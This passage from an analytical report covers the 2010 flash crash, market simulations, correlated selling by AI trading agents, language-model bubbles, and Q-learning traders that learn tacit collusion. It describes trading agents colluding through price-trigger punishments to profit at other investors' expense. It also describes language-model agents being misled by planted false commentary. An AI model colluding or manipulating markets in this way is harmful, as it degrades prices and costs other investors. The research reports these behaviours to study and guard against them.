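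This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because nobody has measured *k* for that afternoon and it would have changed from minute to minute. But the real program did sell faster as volume rose. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the remaining 40,000 in roughly six minutes afterwards. The price was rising during those six minutes, so fast selling alone does not produce a crash. The outcome also depends on how many contracts others are willing to buy and hold.

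### The inventory loop

Market makers limit how much they hold, because a large position could ruin them if the price keeps falling. A market maker near its limit stops buying and may start selling. This leaves fewer buy orders in the book, so the next sale pushes the price down further.

Suppose ten market makers each bid for 100 contracts at every price step. A sale of 1,000 contracts uses up the bids at one step. Then suppose five of them reach their limits, withdraw their bids and each sell 500 contracts to reduce their risk. If another sale of 1,000 arrives at the same time, the total for sale is 3,500 contracts. The remaining market makers bid for only 500 at each step, so the price falls by seven steps. The other five lose money and may then withdraw as well.

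The two loops also strengthen each other. Sales by market makers count as volume, which makes a volume-based program sell more, and its extra sales bring the remaining market makers sooner to the most they will hold. If the 27,000 contracts that the fast traders exchanged in 14 seconds all counted as extra volume, they would have added about 2,400 contracts to the fund's sales over the next minute.

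Kirilenko and colleagues examined the E-mini trades of every account from 3 to 6 May. The combined net holdings of the accounts they classed as intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the 75,000 the fund wanted to sell. This fits a theory by Huang and Wang, cited in the paper, that market makers keep too little capacity to absorb a sudden wave of selling because being in the market all the time is costly. In the theory, the price can therefore crash without any bad news.

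The slower intermediaries, whom the paper calls Market Makers, usually bought as the price fell and sold as it rose, but this relationship changed during the crash. High-frequency traders tended to buy within the same second that the price rose and to sell as it fell, both before and during the crash. On the three days before the crash, the price also tended to rise in the second after they had been net buyers, and it stayed higher for at least 20 seconds. This pattern fits latency arbitrage, and traders who follow it do little to absorb shocks. Their ordinary behaviour was enough to make the crash worse, without their panicking or stopping trading.

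### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' report treats the fund's sale as the trigger. Waddell & Reed, the American fund company that made the sale, disagreed. In a statement reported in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company said that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily and that the E-mini had rallied while it was selling. The E-mini did rally while the fund sold its last 40,000 contracts, after the pause, but the price had dropped steeply while it sold the first 35,000.

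In a reply quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), CME defended the fund, pointing out that the sale made up 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was under way, and that the market had clearly turned negative before the sale began. But volume is a poor measure of how many contracts anyone wanted to keep, because much of it consisted of the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. The sale was over twelve times the most that all the intermediaries held together, and it was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year.

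Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry also found the official explanation unconvincing. The data company Nanex argued that the fund placed only orders that waited for a buyer, which would have put much less pressure on the price than selling at the best bid. However, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the fund's trades and found that half its orders were market orders. They suggest that the crash deepened because arbitrage broke down between the E-mini and a large fund that tracks the same index. Another study found that order flow was unusually one-sided and risky for hours beforehand, which suggests that the market was vulnerable before the sale started.

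Sources agree more about the role of high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude in slides on their study that these traders did not cause the crash, and the regulators likewise say they made it worse but did not start it.

American authorities identified a new suspect in April 2015, when they charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them to mislead other traders. On 6 May his program had kept sell orders worth up to about $200 million in the book for more than two hours, always far enough from the best price that they were unlikely to trade. These orders made the market look full of sellers. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

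He pleaded guilty to manipulating the market, but that doesn't establish that he caused the crash. He had used similar methods on many other days when no crash followed, and according to the authorities he turned the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall. His orders may well have scared off some buyers, leaving fewer buy orders in the book when the fund's sales reached it.

The most plausible explanation is that a program sold a very large amount without regard to price, in a nervous market where intermediaries had little capacity to hold what it sold. Albert Kyle and Anna Obizhaeva found that prices in flash crashes fell further than the size of the orders would predict, which supports the idea that something amplified the sale. Researchers have tried to recreate the crash because it is impossible to tell from one afternoon how much each factor contributed.

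### A simulated replay

The most detailed attempt is by Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues (2024), in *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis*. Their artificial E-mini market has a full limit order book and moves in steps of 100 milliseconds, so a nine-hour day has 324,000 steps. It contains 140 ordinary traders:

| Traders | Number | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Value traders | 30 | Buy below the fundamental value and sell above it, at most once every ten seconds |
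| Long-term momentum traders | 30 | Follow slow price trends |
| Short-term momentum traders | 30 | Follow the last few price changes |
| Noise traders | 30 | Buy or sell at random |
| Market makers | 20 | Offer both to buy and to sell until they reach an inventory limit |

The value traders' total demand depends on the gap between the fundamental value *V* and the price *P*:

demand = κ₁(V − P) + κ₂(V − P)³

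The replay uses κ₁ = 0.139 and κ₂ = 0.456, so doubling the gap from 1 to 2 multiplies demand by 6.6. The cubed term therefore causes strong buying once the price is far too low. A market maker that reaches its limit cancels its offers, sells at whatever price it can get until its position is nearly zero, and then stays out of the market for 20 minutes.

Gao and colleagues calibrated seven parameters separately for each day from 3 to 6 May 2010, using only the morning's data for 6 May. They compared the simulation with real data on fat tails, volatility, and the correlations of returns and squared returns, and weighted the gaps much as in the method of simulated moments. They narrowed the search with a machine-learning model that approximated the simulator, then searched more finely around its best answer.

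The model fit well overall, and a statistical test did not reject it on any of the four days. For nine statistics on each day, at least half of the runs fell within the range of uncertainty around the real value in 33 of the 36 cases. The worst result was volatility on 3 May, where no run fell within that range.

The replay included an institution that started selling at 2:30 p.m. and aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume. The market makers bought at first, and the price slid by 2.6% in about 11 minutes. At 2:40:50 many of them hit their limits and began to sell, mostly to other market makers, who then hit theirs. The price dropped by more than 4% in the next 90 seconds. At one point there were no buy orders left, and the spread widened to more than 20 ticks. The value traders eventually bought enough to stop the fall, and the price recovered while the institution was still selling.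 From 2:30 to the low, the price fell by around 7%, as it did in the real crash.

This match is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers adjusted the institution's settings, the inventory limits and the value traders' speed until they got a realistic crash. The simulated institution sells 120,000 contracts, not 75,000. They say all other parameters kept the values calibrated on the morning of 6 May, but all seven values listed for the replay differ from their calibration results.

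Each simulated market maker can also hold 7,000 contracts, more than all the real intermediaries held together at any time. The recovery is partly built in too. Gao and colleagues estimated the fundamental value by smoothing the whole day's real prices, using later prices as well as earlier ones, so the value traders act on a value that already reflects the rebound. The replay shows that the inventory loop can produce a crash of this shape, but not that it did so in 2010.

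The simulation is more useful for experiments that change one setting at a time. Gao and colleagues ran these experiments on the large crash and on small ones. The simulations of small crashes have only five market makers, and traders who occasionally send a burst of orders replace the institution. In a typical small crash, the price fell by 0.8% in nine seconds.

| Setting changed | Effect on the large crash | Effect on small crashes |
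|---|---|---|
| Institution's share of volume | Deeper up to about 5%, then hardly any change | Not tested |
| Inventory limit of each market maker | Deeper up to about 8,000 contracts, then shallower | Higher limits made them rarer, and first deeper, then shallower |
| How often value traders can act | Shallower the more often they act | No clear effect |

The first result suggests that the fund would have caused almost as deep a crash by selling at 6% of volume instead of 9%. Gao and colleagues explain that, at a certain price, enough value traders enter the market to buy everything the institution is selling, however fast it sells. They did not vary the total size of the sale, so the study cannot show how large a sale the market could have absorbed.

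A higher inventory limit lets market makers absorb more selling before they give up, but leaves them with more to sell when they do. Gao and colleagues think that real limits are mostly in the range where raising them makes a large crash worse, and suggest that regulators could cap them. In their results, however, lower limits made small crashes more frequent.

The value traders' speed had the clearest effect. When they could act every 100 milliseconds, like the market makers, the crash shrank to a small shock. The paper presents this as support for the idea that flash crashes come from a mismatch in speed. But each value trader's chance of buying per turn stayed the same, so a trader with a hundred times as many turns could also buy far more in total. At the usual rate of one turn every ten seconds, all 30 together can buy at most 3,000 contracts in that time. Some of the improvement probably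 came from the extra buying power rather than from speed. A fairer test would reduce the size of their orders as their speed increased.

The model also has no stock market, so it leaves out the arbitrageurs who spread the real crash. Its traders cannot change their strategies. Its market makers represent all high-frequency traders, although Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest real traders behaved quite differently from slower market makers.

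### Detecting that market makers are withdrawing

A trader that noticed early that market makers were withdrawing could slow its selling, and an exchange could pause the market. But buy orders also disappear when bad news arrives, and the price should then fall. Real order-book data do not show why the orders disappeared. Researchers from Stony Brook University and Bloomberg used the ABIDES simulator in *When Quotes Crumble* (Xu, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) to create examples where they knew the cause.

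The simulated market has 150 noise agents, 100 value agents, five momentum agents and one market maker. Each time the market maker becomes active, there is a 5% chance that it redistributes its orders at random between the two sides of the book for one second. If its orders total 1,000 shares, it might put 900 on the sell side and only 100 on the buy side. Other traders can then easily use up the buy orders, and the best bid falls even though the share is worth as much as before.

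The researchers' detector looks for moments when orders at the best price run out and are not replaced. It discards cases where both sides of the book move or the price does not bounce back, since these suggest news. A small neural network then estimates how likely each remaining case is to be a real withdrawal. Given one real and one false case, the network ranked the real one higher 91% of the time in a normal market, compared with 67% for fixed rules. Its advantage over the rules was smaller in a very volatile market.

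Xu and colleagues state that they did not study why market makers withdraw. In their simulation, withdrawals happen by chance, so the study is not evidence that either loop causes crashes. The detector is also designed for small disturbances. It rejects any case in which its estimate of the true price moves by more than five ticks during the event, so it would probably misclassify the steepest part of a flash crash as news.

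### Simulated Bitcoin crashes

Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, apply the same ideas to a simulation of Bitcoin perpetual futures, which never expire, trade around the clock and have much thinner order books. Their data cover 66 drops between June 2020 and December 2024 in which the price fell by at least 3% within five minutes. The price then regained at least half the loss in 43 of them. The simulation does not recreate any one particular crash.

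The simulated market has 100 agents: momentum traders, noise traders, market makers, and contrarians who buy after deep falls. Its market makers withdraw when volatility passes a threshold, not when they hold too much. Before the simulation started, a language model, Mistral-7B, proposed how aggressively each type trades, how often it cancels orders, and when market makers withdraw. The model did not trade, so the study provides no evidence about how language-model traders behave in a crash.

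| Source of the agents' settings | Runs with a crash | Kurtosis of returns |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 17.6% | 29 |
| Earlier simulation studies | 15.2% | 77 |
| Random values from a wide range | 0.8% | 26 |
| Real crash data | – | 8,582 |

The language model's settings produced far more crashes than random settings, but hardly more than settings copied from earlier studies. Every version had much thinner tails than the real data. Pham and colleagues call this comparison somewhat unfair, because the real figure comes only from periods around crashes. They also attribute the thinner tails to their price formula, which moves the price in proportion to net orders, and to their agents, which act independently and so rarely all withdraw at once.

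The paper's main finding is that "leverage" amplifies crashes. In a statistical model of the simulation runs, lowering leverage by one standard deviation reduced the predicted crash rate from 17.6% to 13.6%, while lowering the imbalance between buying and selling barely changed it. The paper calculates leverage from how fast the price is moving and accelerating, relative to its volatility, so the finding mostly means that a crash is more likely when the price is already moving abruptly. Leverage normally means trading with borrowed money, and forced sales by indebted traders are a well-known danger in Bitcoin markets, but the simulation has no data on forced sales. Pham and colleagues limit their causal claims to the simulator.

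### Reported crashes caused by AI agents

Blogs by companies that sell AI software describe two market crashes, in February and March 2026, that AI agents supposedly caused. No regulator, exchange or major news organisation is known to have confirmed either one, so these accounts are not evidence of what AI agents do in real markets. The FMSB's finding that no firm is known to use generative AI in direct trading also casts doubt on them, although it would not cover private investors or most cryptocurrency traders.

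A confirmed crash would not by itself show that AI agents had caused it. After the 2010 flash crash, investigators needed almost five months and the records of every account to reconstruct what happened in a single futures contract, and one trader's role became known only five years later. To attribute a crash to AI agents, investigators would also need to know which accounts the agents ran and what the agents were responding to, and ordinary order-book data don't include that information.

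## When many agents react alike

In the days around the flash crash, the intermediaries in the E-mini market never held more than 6,000 contracts combined. The risk that other traders will overwhelm that capacity depends less on their number than on how often they all want to sell at the same time. Trading agents can end up selling together without communicating.

### Why correlation matters more than numbers

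Suppose each of N agents places a net order to buy or sell, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. If the orders of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the combined order is

σ √[ N(1 + (N − 1)ρ) ]

because the total variance consists of N individual variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². For 100 agents, this is 10σ if they act independently and about 55σ if ρ is 0.3.

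If σ is 100 contracts, the combined order has a standard deviation of 1,000 contracts when the agents are independent and about 5,500 when they are correlated. If the combined order is normally distributed, the agents would try to sell more than 6,000 contracts at once about one time in a billion when independent and about one time in seven when correlated.

The last column of the table gives the number of independent agents that would diversify equally well, which is N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

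| Agents | Correlation | Standard deviation of total | Equivalent independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10σ | 100 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 24σ | 17 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 55σ | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 100σ | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 2,238σ | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 5,478σ | 3.3 |

The equivalent number of independent agents cannot exceed 1/ρ, so with a correlation of ρ = 0.3, even 10,000 agents diversify no better than three or four independent ones.

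Correlated orders are not always a problem. If a company's profits double, all its investors should think the shares are worth more, and the price adjusts sooner if they act on the news together. Correlated orders become dangerous when agents trade together for reasons unrelated to value, or sell faster than anyone else can buy.

### Where the correlation comes from

Investors who consult the same language model will probably get similar readings of the same announcement. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), a simulation study of automated wealth management, cites figures showing that one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. Among businesses that build on language models, three providers received 88% of the spending.

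Agents that run on different models may still read the same news feed, or work from the same prompt if one platform serves thousands of clients. Risk limits can align their trades more strongly, because a rule to sell when volatility rises makes agents with opposite opinions sell on the same day. Programs trained separately by the same method can also acquire the same bias.

Correlated selling long predates language models. Before the crash of October 1987, investors managed $60–90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance", a formula for selling as prices fell. In August 2007, quantitative funds with similar holdings cut their positions at the same time. The evidence on AI agents comes almost entirely from simulations rather than real markets.

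Different language models also trade more alike than one would expect from their separate brands. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and fundamental value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. For each model, they removed the part of its orders that responded to the gap and compared the remainders. The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for a single model. Averaging across more models could not reduce it below about 0.010, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.5 between different models' remainders.

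Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, while pairs from the same provider were not significantly more alike than other pairs. But seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the link with capability is less certain than the reported significance levels suggest.

### Shared information, true and false

Ross and colleagues then put copies of a single model into a simulated market with random traders. The fundamental value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90, and every agent could see this value. The more language-model agents there were, the more closely the price followed the value. Their similarity helped here because they were all right about the value. When they made up the whole market, the gap between price and value averaged 1.33 to 2.10, depending on the model.

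In another version, every agent received eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. The average gap was five to seven times the baseline, and the market became less stable than one with only random traders. Every order had pushed the price towards the value when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments the share that did so fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

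This was a harsh test, since real commentary is rarely unanimous. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so some of the damage may reflect obedience rather than poor judgement. The test does show that an attacker who can reach the information many agents share does not need to deceive them one by one. But because each market contained copies of only one model, the test did not measure the correlation between different models and does not show that more capable models make markets riskier.

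### Investors in a fragile fund

The trading agents in that market had a correct answer available to them. Investors deciding whether to leave a fund may not, because the best choice depends on what the others do. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, studied this problem with a simulated mutual fund that has 50 investors, 30 of whom can redeem their shares early. Redeeming pays 1 for certain. To raise that money, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the loss falls on those who stay. If W investors redeem, each remaining investor receives

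[(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)] × 2θ

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the economy. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 others do. It therefore makes sense to stay only if fewer than 20 others leave. When θ is below 0.5, redeeming is always better, and when it is above a level just under 0.77, staying is always better. In between, everyone staying and everyone leaving are both stable outcomes.

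Anand and colleagues ran the game with 30 Q-learning investors, which trained for 500,000 rounds, and with 30 copies of the language model DeepSeek R1. At first, the Q-learners coordinated almost perfectly. All redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher, as if each expected the others to redeem or stay with equal probability.

The researchers then added default risk. Investors who stayed now received the full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average payoff unchanged. Investors who care only about average payoffs should not have reacted, but the Q-learners now redeemed together even when the fund was sound. At θ = 0.8, for example, they redeemed even though staying pays 1.6 on average if everyone stays and slightly more than 1 if all the others leave.

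The bias comes from how the agents learn. Suppose a Q-learner has correctly estimated the value of staying at 1.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, each default multiplies this estimate by 0.9, so five defaults in a row reduce it to 0.94, below the 1 it gets for redeeming. It then switches to redeeming and stops observing what staying would have paid. Only a random experiment could correct the estimate, and experiments become rarer as training goes on. A run of five defaults has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance at θ = 0.8, but it becomes likely over such long training. Each investor that leaves also lowers the payoff for those who stay, which pushes them towards the same mistake.

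Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will avoid cold ones too. In the experiment, a lower learning rate only delayed the rush to redeem. Paying investors 0.75 in a default, with the average return unchanged, lowered the point at which they stopped redeeming by about 0.2. The ECB bulletin contrasts this result, in which learning programs settle on an outcome that harms them all, with algorithmic collusion, in which they settle on one that benefits them all.

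The language-model investors ignored default risk because they calculated average payoffs instead of learning from losses. They also worked out almost exactly how many others would have to redeem before staying became a mistake. But when θ was between 0.5 and 0.77, some redeemed and others stayed, although all had received the same prompt and the researchers had set the models' randomness to its minimum. In their written reasoning, they made different assumptions about one another. Some expected everyone to choose the outcome best for the group, others expected everyone to play safe, and others gave both choices equal odds or prepared for the worst.

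This disagreement disappeared in a further version, where each investor received a private, slightly inaccurate reading of θ instead of seeing θ itself. All the language-model investors now reasoned that the others would redeem if their readings fell below some cutoff, which the theory puts at about 0.57 for this fund. With θ at 0.55 and readings up to 0.05 off, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed. Their choices differed only because their readings did, so an observer who knew θ could predict roughly how many would redeem.

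The ECB bulletin describes Q-learners as unresponsive to such signals. In the working paper, however, when there was no default risk, inaccurate signals made more Q-learners redeem but also kept them from all redeeming together.

The language-model results come from one model that made a single decision. Its choices also depended on the wording, as fewer investors redeemed when the researchers described the same game without mentioning funds or money. A platform that gave all its clients' agents the same prompt could therefore shift many decisions at once.

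### A model of automated wealth management

Kohli simulates AI agents that manage the savings of several thousand clients. The agents follow fixed rules and do not run on language models, although Kohli took the correlation between their opinions from Ross and colleagues. The simulation runs in one-day steps. Each agent forms opinions about 20 large American companies and adjusts its client's holdings to match. The companies' simulated share returns draw on real data from 1990 to 2022.

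Half the agents also have a volatility target, which makes them sell when prices become more volatile. Thirty percent of the agents have a loss limit that halves the client's holdings after a 15% loss. In the standard version, the agents manage 5% of the market.

**How alike the opinions are.** The average correlation between the opinions of two agents is

ρ = (1 − h)[c + (1 − c)H]

Here *h* is the share of the variation that comes from each client's personal circumstances, *c* is the correlation between different providers' models, and *H* is the sum of the providers' squared market shares, a measure of concentration. With h = 0.4, c = 0.48 and H = 0.66, the correlation between two clients' agents' opinions is 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49. However many clients there are, their agents' opinions diversify no better than those of about two independent investors (1/0.49 ≈ 2).

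More providers would not help much. Even if countless equal providers brought H down to zero, the correlation would still be 0.6 × 0.48 ≈ 0.29, which is equivalent to having 3.5 independent investors. This minimum correlation depends heavily on *h*, for which Kohli cites no measurement. At *h* = 0.8, the first calculation would give about six investors instead of two.

**How selling multiplies.** If a 1% fall in prices triggers enough automatic selling to cause a further fall of κ%, an initial fall Δ grows to

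Δ + κΔ + κ²Δ + … = Δ / (1 − κ)

With κ = 0.5, a 2% fall becomes 4%, and with κ = 0.8 it becomes 10%. If κ reaches 1, the selling never stops. In this simplified version, κ rises in proportion to the share of the market that the agents manage, so above a critical share any fall would become a collapse.

The multiplier matters much less in the full simulation, where four times as much selling moves the price only twice as far, so each round of selling has less effect than the formula implies. Even when Kohli made price moves proportional to selling and gave every agent automatic limits, κ reached only 0.06, for a multiplier of 1.06. Most of the damage in this model therefore comes from the initial simultaneous selling, and little from the spiral that follows.

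That is reassuring only if other investors keep trading. When Kohli assumed they would withdraw much more sharply in a crisis, one of three simulated economies collapsed.

Kohli measures the damage by the five-day, market-wide fall that the agents themselves cause in the worst 1% of cases. The fall was 0.62% when the agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. It did not increase when more of the agents used the same provider. Agents' opinions mostly make them sell one share to buy another, which has little effect on the market as a whole, whereas risk limits make them sell everything at once.

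Concentration did matter when one provider's model went wrong. A false signal lasting five days caused a 1.05% fall when it reached a provider with 80% of the agents, but only a 0.19% fall when that provider had 10%. When the signal reached every provider, the fall was about 1.2% regardless of their market shares.

Kohli also argues that concentration leads agents to crowd into the same individual shares, but the evidence is weak. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones changed the largest price moves in single shares by 1% to 3%, which is within the margin of error.

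The table shows how each remedy changed the worst five-day falls and clients' risk-adjusted returns after costs. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Remedy | Change in worst falls | Effect on clients (basis points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% ± 5 | +3 ± 22 |
| Twice as much personalisation | +6% ± 3 | +41 ± 13 |
| Heavy random noise in opinions | +12% ± 4 | −226 ± 26 |
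| Trades spread over five days | −24% ± 6 | +40 ± 13 |
| Risk limits that vary between clients | −52% ± 6 | −2 ± 28 |
| Cap on agents' total trading on busy days | −35% ± 4 | 0 ± 21 |
| Spread trades, varied limits and cap together | −63% ± 4 | +36 ± 34 |

The right remedy depends on the rule that causes the selling. Varying the limits worked best for volatility targets, because all agents see the same rise in volatility. Spreading out the trades worked best for loss limits, which cause large, sudden sales. Part of the benefit of slower trading may come from trading less, since annual turnover dropped from about 100% of the portfolio to 60%.

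Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with the three remedies combined. In the 2008 replay, they made the final low slightly shallower because they had sold early and were already buying back. These figures are best read as comparisons between designs, because the model has no bargain hunters to step in when agents push prices too low, and nobody knows what share of the market such agents will manage.

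### Bubbles among language-model traders

Agents can also drive prices up together. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) built markets in which 20 copies of a language model traded a share for 20 rounds. The share had a constant fundamental value of 14. The average price across the 14 models tested rose well above that value and then fell back, as it often does when people play this game.

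The agents expected recent price changes to continue. A 10% rise in one round raised their forecast of the return over the next ten rounds by about 6 percentage points. They also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. During bubbles, many wrote that the share was overpriced but that they planned to sell it to someone else in time.

The average does not show how much the models differed. For a share worth 14, the typical pricing error was more than 10 for GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.1, but close to zero for DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. These differences help explain why Henning and colleagues, who tested other models, found prices close to the fundamental value.

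Prompts had a strong effect too. Bubbles grew when Ouyang and Sui told every agent to follow trends and shrank when they told every agent to focus on the fundamental value. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require stabilising prompts. But the fundamental value in this market was constant and easy to calculate. In a real market it is harder to estimate, so agents told to focus on it could all make the same mistake.

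Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used a different game, in which six agents forecast a price that depends on their own forecasts:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

If all six forecasters predict 60, the price is 60, which is the fundamental value. If all six predict 200, the price is 193, so their forecast is nearly right even though it is far above the fundamental value. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Of 15 models, four produced bubbles in every run, one did so in 40% of runs, and ten never did. Human players had produced bubbles in five out of six markets.

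The models that formed bubbles were of intermediate strength. Weaker models did not extrapolate strongly enough, while the strongest calculated the value of 60 and stuck to it. One mid-sized model, Qwen3-14B, formed bubbles only with step-by-step reasoning switched on.

Mixing the models did not make the market reliably stable. The researchers combined six different models, only two of which formed bubbles on their own, and ran the same market 50 times. A bubble formed in 26 runs, sometimes after a long calm period.

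The stronger models changed their behaviour. When Gemini 3 Flash played with five copies of Qwen3-14B, it first forecast 60, then tried to predict the others' forecasts. It earned more than they did and made the price swings larger. GPT-5 Mini also began to follow the trend, but it did so more cautiously and dampened the swings. In this game, it can be sensible for an agent to join a bubble it cannot stop.

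Both studies' designs make bubbles easier to form. Saxena's price formula turns optimism directly into higher prices, and Ouyang and Sui's agents could not sell borrowed shares to profit from a fall in prices. The findings also may not apply to newer models, because behaviour changed so much between two versions of Llama.

### Herding, variety and speed

Evidence that AI agents herd is compatible with evidence that they vary. Language models differ widely in how they value a share and in what they expect others to do, especially when a problem has no single right answer. They become much more alike when they all see a signal that points in one direction, such as unanimous commentary or a price that keeps rising. A group of agents can therefore look diverse in calm markets and still sell together in a crisis.

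Counting the models in use is a poor way to measure this risk. In 240 simulated economies, Kohli found that the concentration of providers did not help forecast severe falls. An index based on the agents' combined orders, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation. The index would probably do less well in a real market because it comes from the same model that generated the test data. Its advantage is that it measures what agents do rather than which software they use. The BIS's Project Logos may provide a better test.

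None of these results requires superhuman speed. The fund investors choose without seeing one another's decisions, the bubbles form however long the rounds last, and a false report can mislead slow agents as easily as fast ones.

Timing affects how much damage correlated selling causes. In Kohli's model, severe falls were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large when agents checked their limits every day and traded at once as when agents with the same opinions reviewed each client every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The exact ratio is uncertain, but spreading out sales reduces the damage because other investors have time to buy.

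The same reasoning applies to much shorter periods, although testing it would require a model with steps shorter than a day. A market might easily absorb a combined sale of 5,500 contracts over a week. But if 100 language-model agents read the same headline and each takes about a second to respond, most of their orders will arrive before market makers can resell what they bought from the first few.

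## When agents learn to collude or manipulate

The investors who fled the simulated fund all made the same mistake and lost money. Learning agents can also adapt to one another in ways that earn them money at everyone else's expense. Two programs may each learn to compete less because they earn more that way, or one program may learn to move the price and profit from how others react. This can happen without the programs communicating or their designers intending it.

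Economists studied the problem earlier with programs that set product prices. As *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) recounts, Emilio Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that competing Q-learners learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish any rival that undercut them. Colluding is harder for traders in a financial market, because they see prices but usually not who placed each order.

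### What a Q-learner remembers

The Q-learning rule can be rewritten as a weighted average of past experience and the latest result:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Each update changes only the entry for the action the agent just took, so the agent learns nothing about what its other actions would have earned.

After many updates, a result from *h* updates ago has a weight of α(1 − α)^h. With α = 0.01, the latest 100 results make up 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% of the total weight. Even after millions of rounds, the estimate is only about as reliable as a plain average of 200 results, so it stays noisy if profits are noisy.

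### Two informed traders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put two Q-learning speculators into a simulated market based on economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model. In each round, they trade a new asset, such as an option about to expire, whose value averages 1.

1. Both speculators learn the asset's value and choose one of 15 order sizes.
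2. Noise traders, who know nothing about the value, add a random order.
3. A market maker sees only the total order and sets the price. It tries to avoid both pricing errors and a large inventory.
4. Investors who ignore news buy if the price is below 1 and sell if it is above.
5. The asset pays out its value, and each speculator earns the difference between value and price on every unit it bought.

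Under the study's main settings, the price is about 1 + 0.002 × (total order), so each unit one speculator buys raises the price for both. The table applies the model's formulas to an asset worth 2, leaving out noise.

| Behaviour | A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 167 | 167 | 1.67 | 56 | 56 |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 125 | 125 | 1.50 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
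| A breaks ranks | 187.5 | 125 | 1.63 | 70 | 47 |

The speculators' combined profit is highest when both limit their buying, but each can gain for one round by buying more. With little noise trading, the Q-learners captured about 75% of the difference between competitive and cartel profits. Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level, compared with 12.5% for a perfect cartel of two.

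Dou and colleagues found that stronger collusion made the market less liquid and prices less accurate. Based on the model's formulas, each speculator in the example would have to buy roughly 146 units to earn 75% of the possible extra profit, and the price would be 1.58. The pricing error would rise by about a quarter, from 0.33 to 0.42, a proportionally larger increase than the speculators' gain.

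### Punishment triggered by prices

Neither speculator sees the other's order, but both remember the asset's price and value from the last round. If the asset was worth 2 and the price was only 1.50, both must have held back. A price of 1.63 suggests somebody bought more.

The Q-learners end up acting as if they reasoned this way, although they do not. Early in training, they choose mostly at random, and large orders earn well against a random opponent. As they experiment less, both place large orders, and their estimates of what these orders earn fall to the competitive level. Through occasional experiments, they then learn that small orders earn more after the price has moved only moderately. Once both agents place small orders in that situation, the price moves moderately again, so they keep placing small orders. After a strong price move, large orders are still the best response, so both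 go back to them for a while. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, in which the return to large orders works as a punishment.

Dou and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. After training finished, they added a surprise order that moved the price against the speculators. A surprise of 0.25% of a speculator's average order had no effect on the next round. Surprises of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to larger orders of about the same size, as a trigger would produce, followed by a weaker reaction one round later. In the second test, they removed the previous price from what the agents could see, and the extra profits disappeared. This is strong evidence that the agents were using the price to discipline each other.

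The strategy works only if traders can infer from the price what a rival did. In the main low-noise case, the noise traders' orders had a standard deviation of 0.1 units, while in the example above the two speculators buy about 290 units between them. Few real markets have so little noise relative to informed trading. The strategy also needs many investors who ignore news. Without them, the market maker reads each order mainly as a clue to the value, so informed traders have to trade cautiously to keep their information valuable. They then can't tell well enough from the price whether a rival has held back.

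### A learning bias that pays

When the researchers added much more noise, the punishments stopped but the extra profits continued. Collusive profits first fell as noise increased, then rose again for a different reason.

A speculator that buys 187.5 units is more exposed to noise than one that buys 125. Noise orders with a standard deviation of 100 units move the price by about 0.2, which shifts the profit by 37.5 on the larger order and 25 on the smaller one. Against a rival that holds back, the larger order earns only about 8 more on average, so a run of bad luck can make it look worse than it is. The agent then stops choosing that order, which is the same hot stove effect seen among the fund investors. A run of good luck does less lasting damage because the agent keeps choosing the order until its estimate comes back down.

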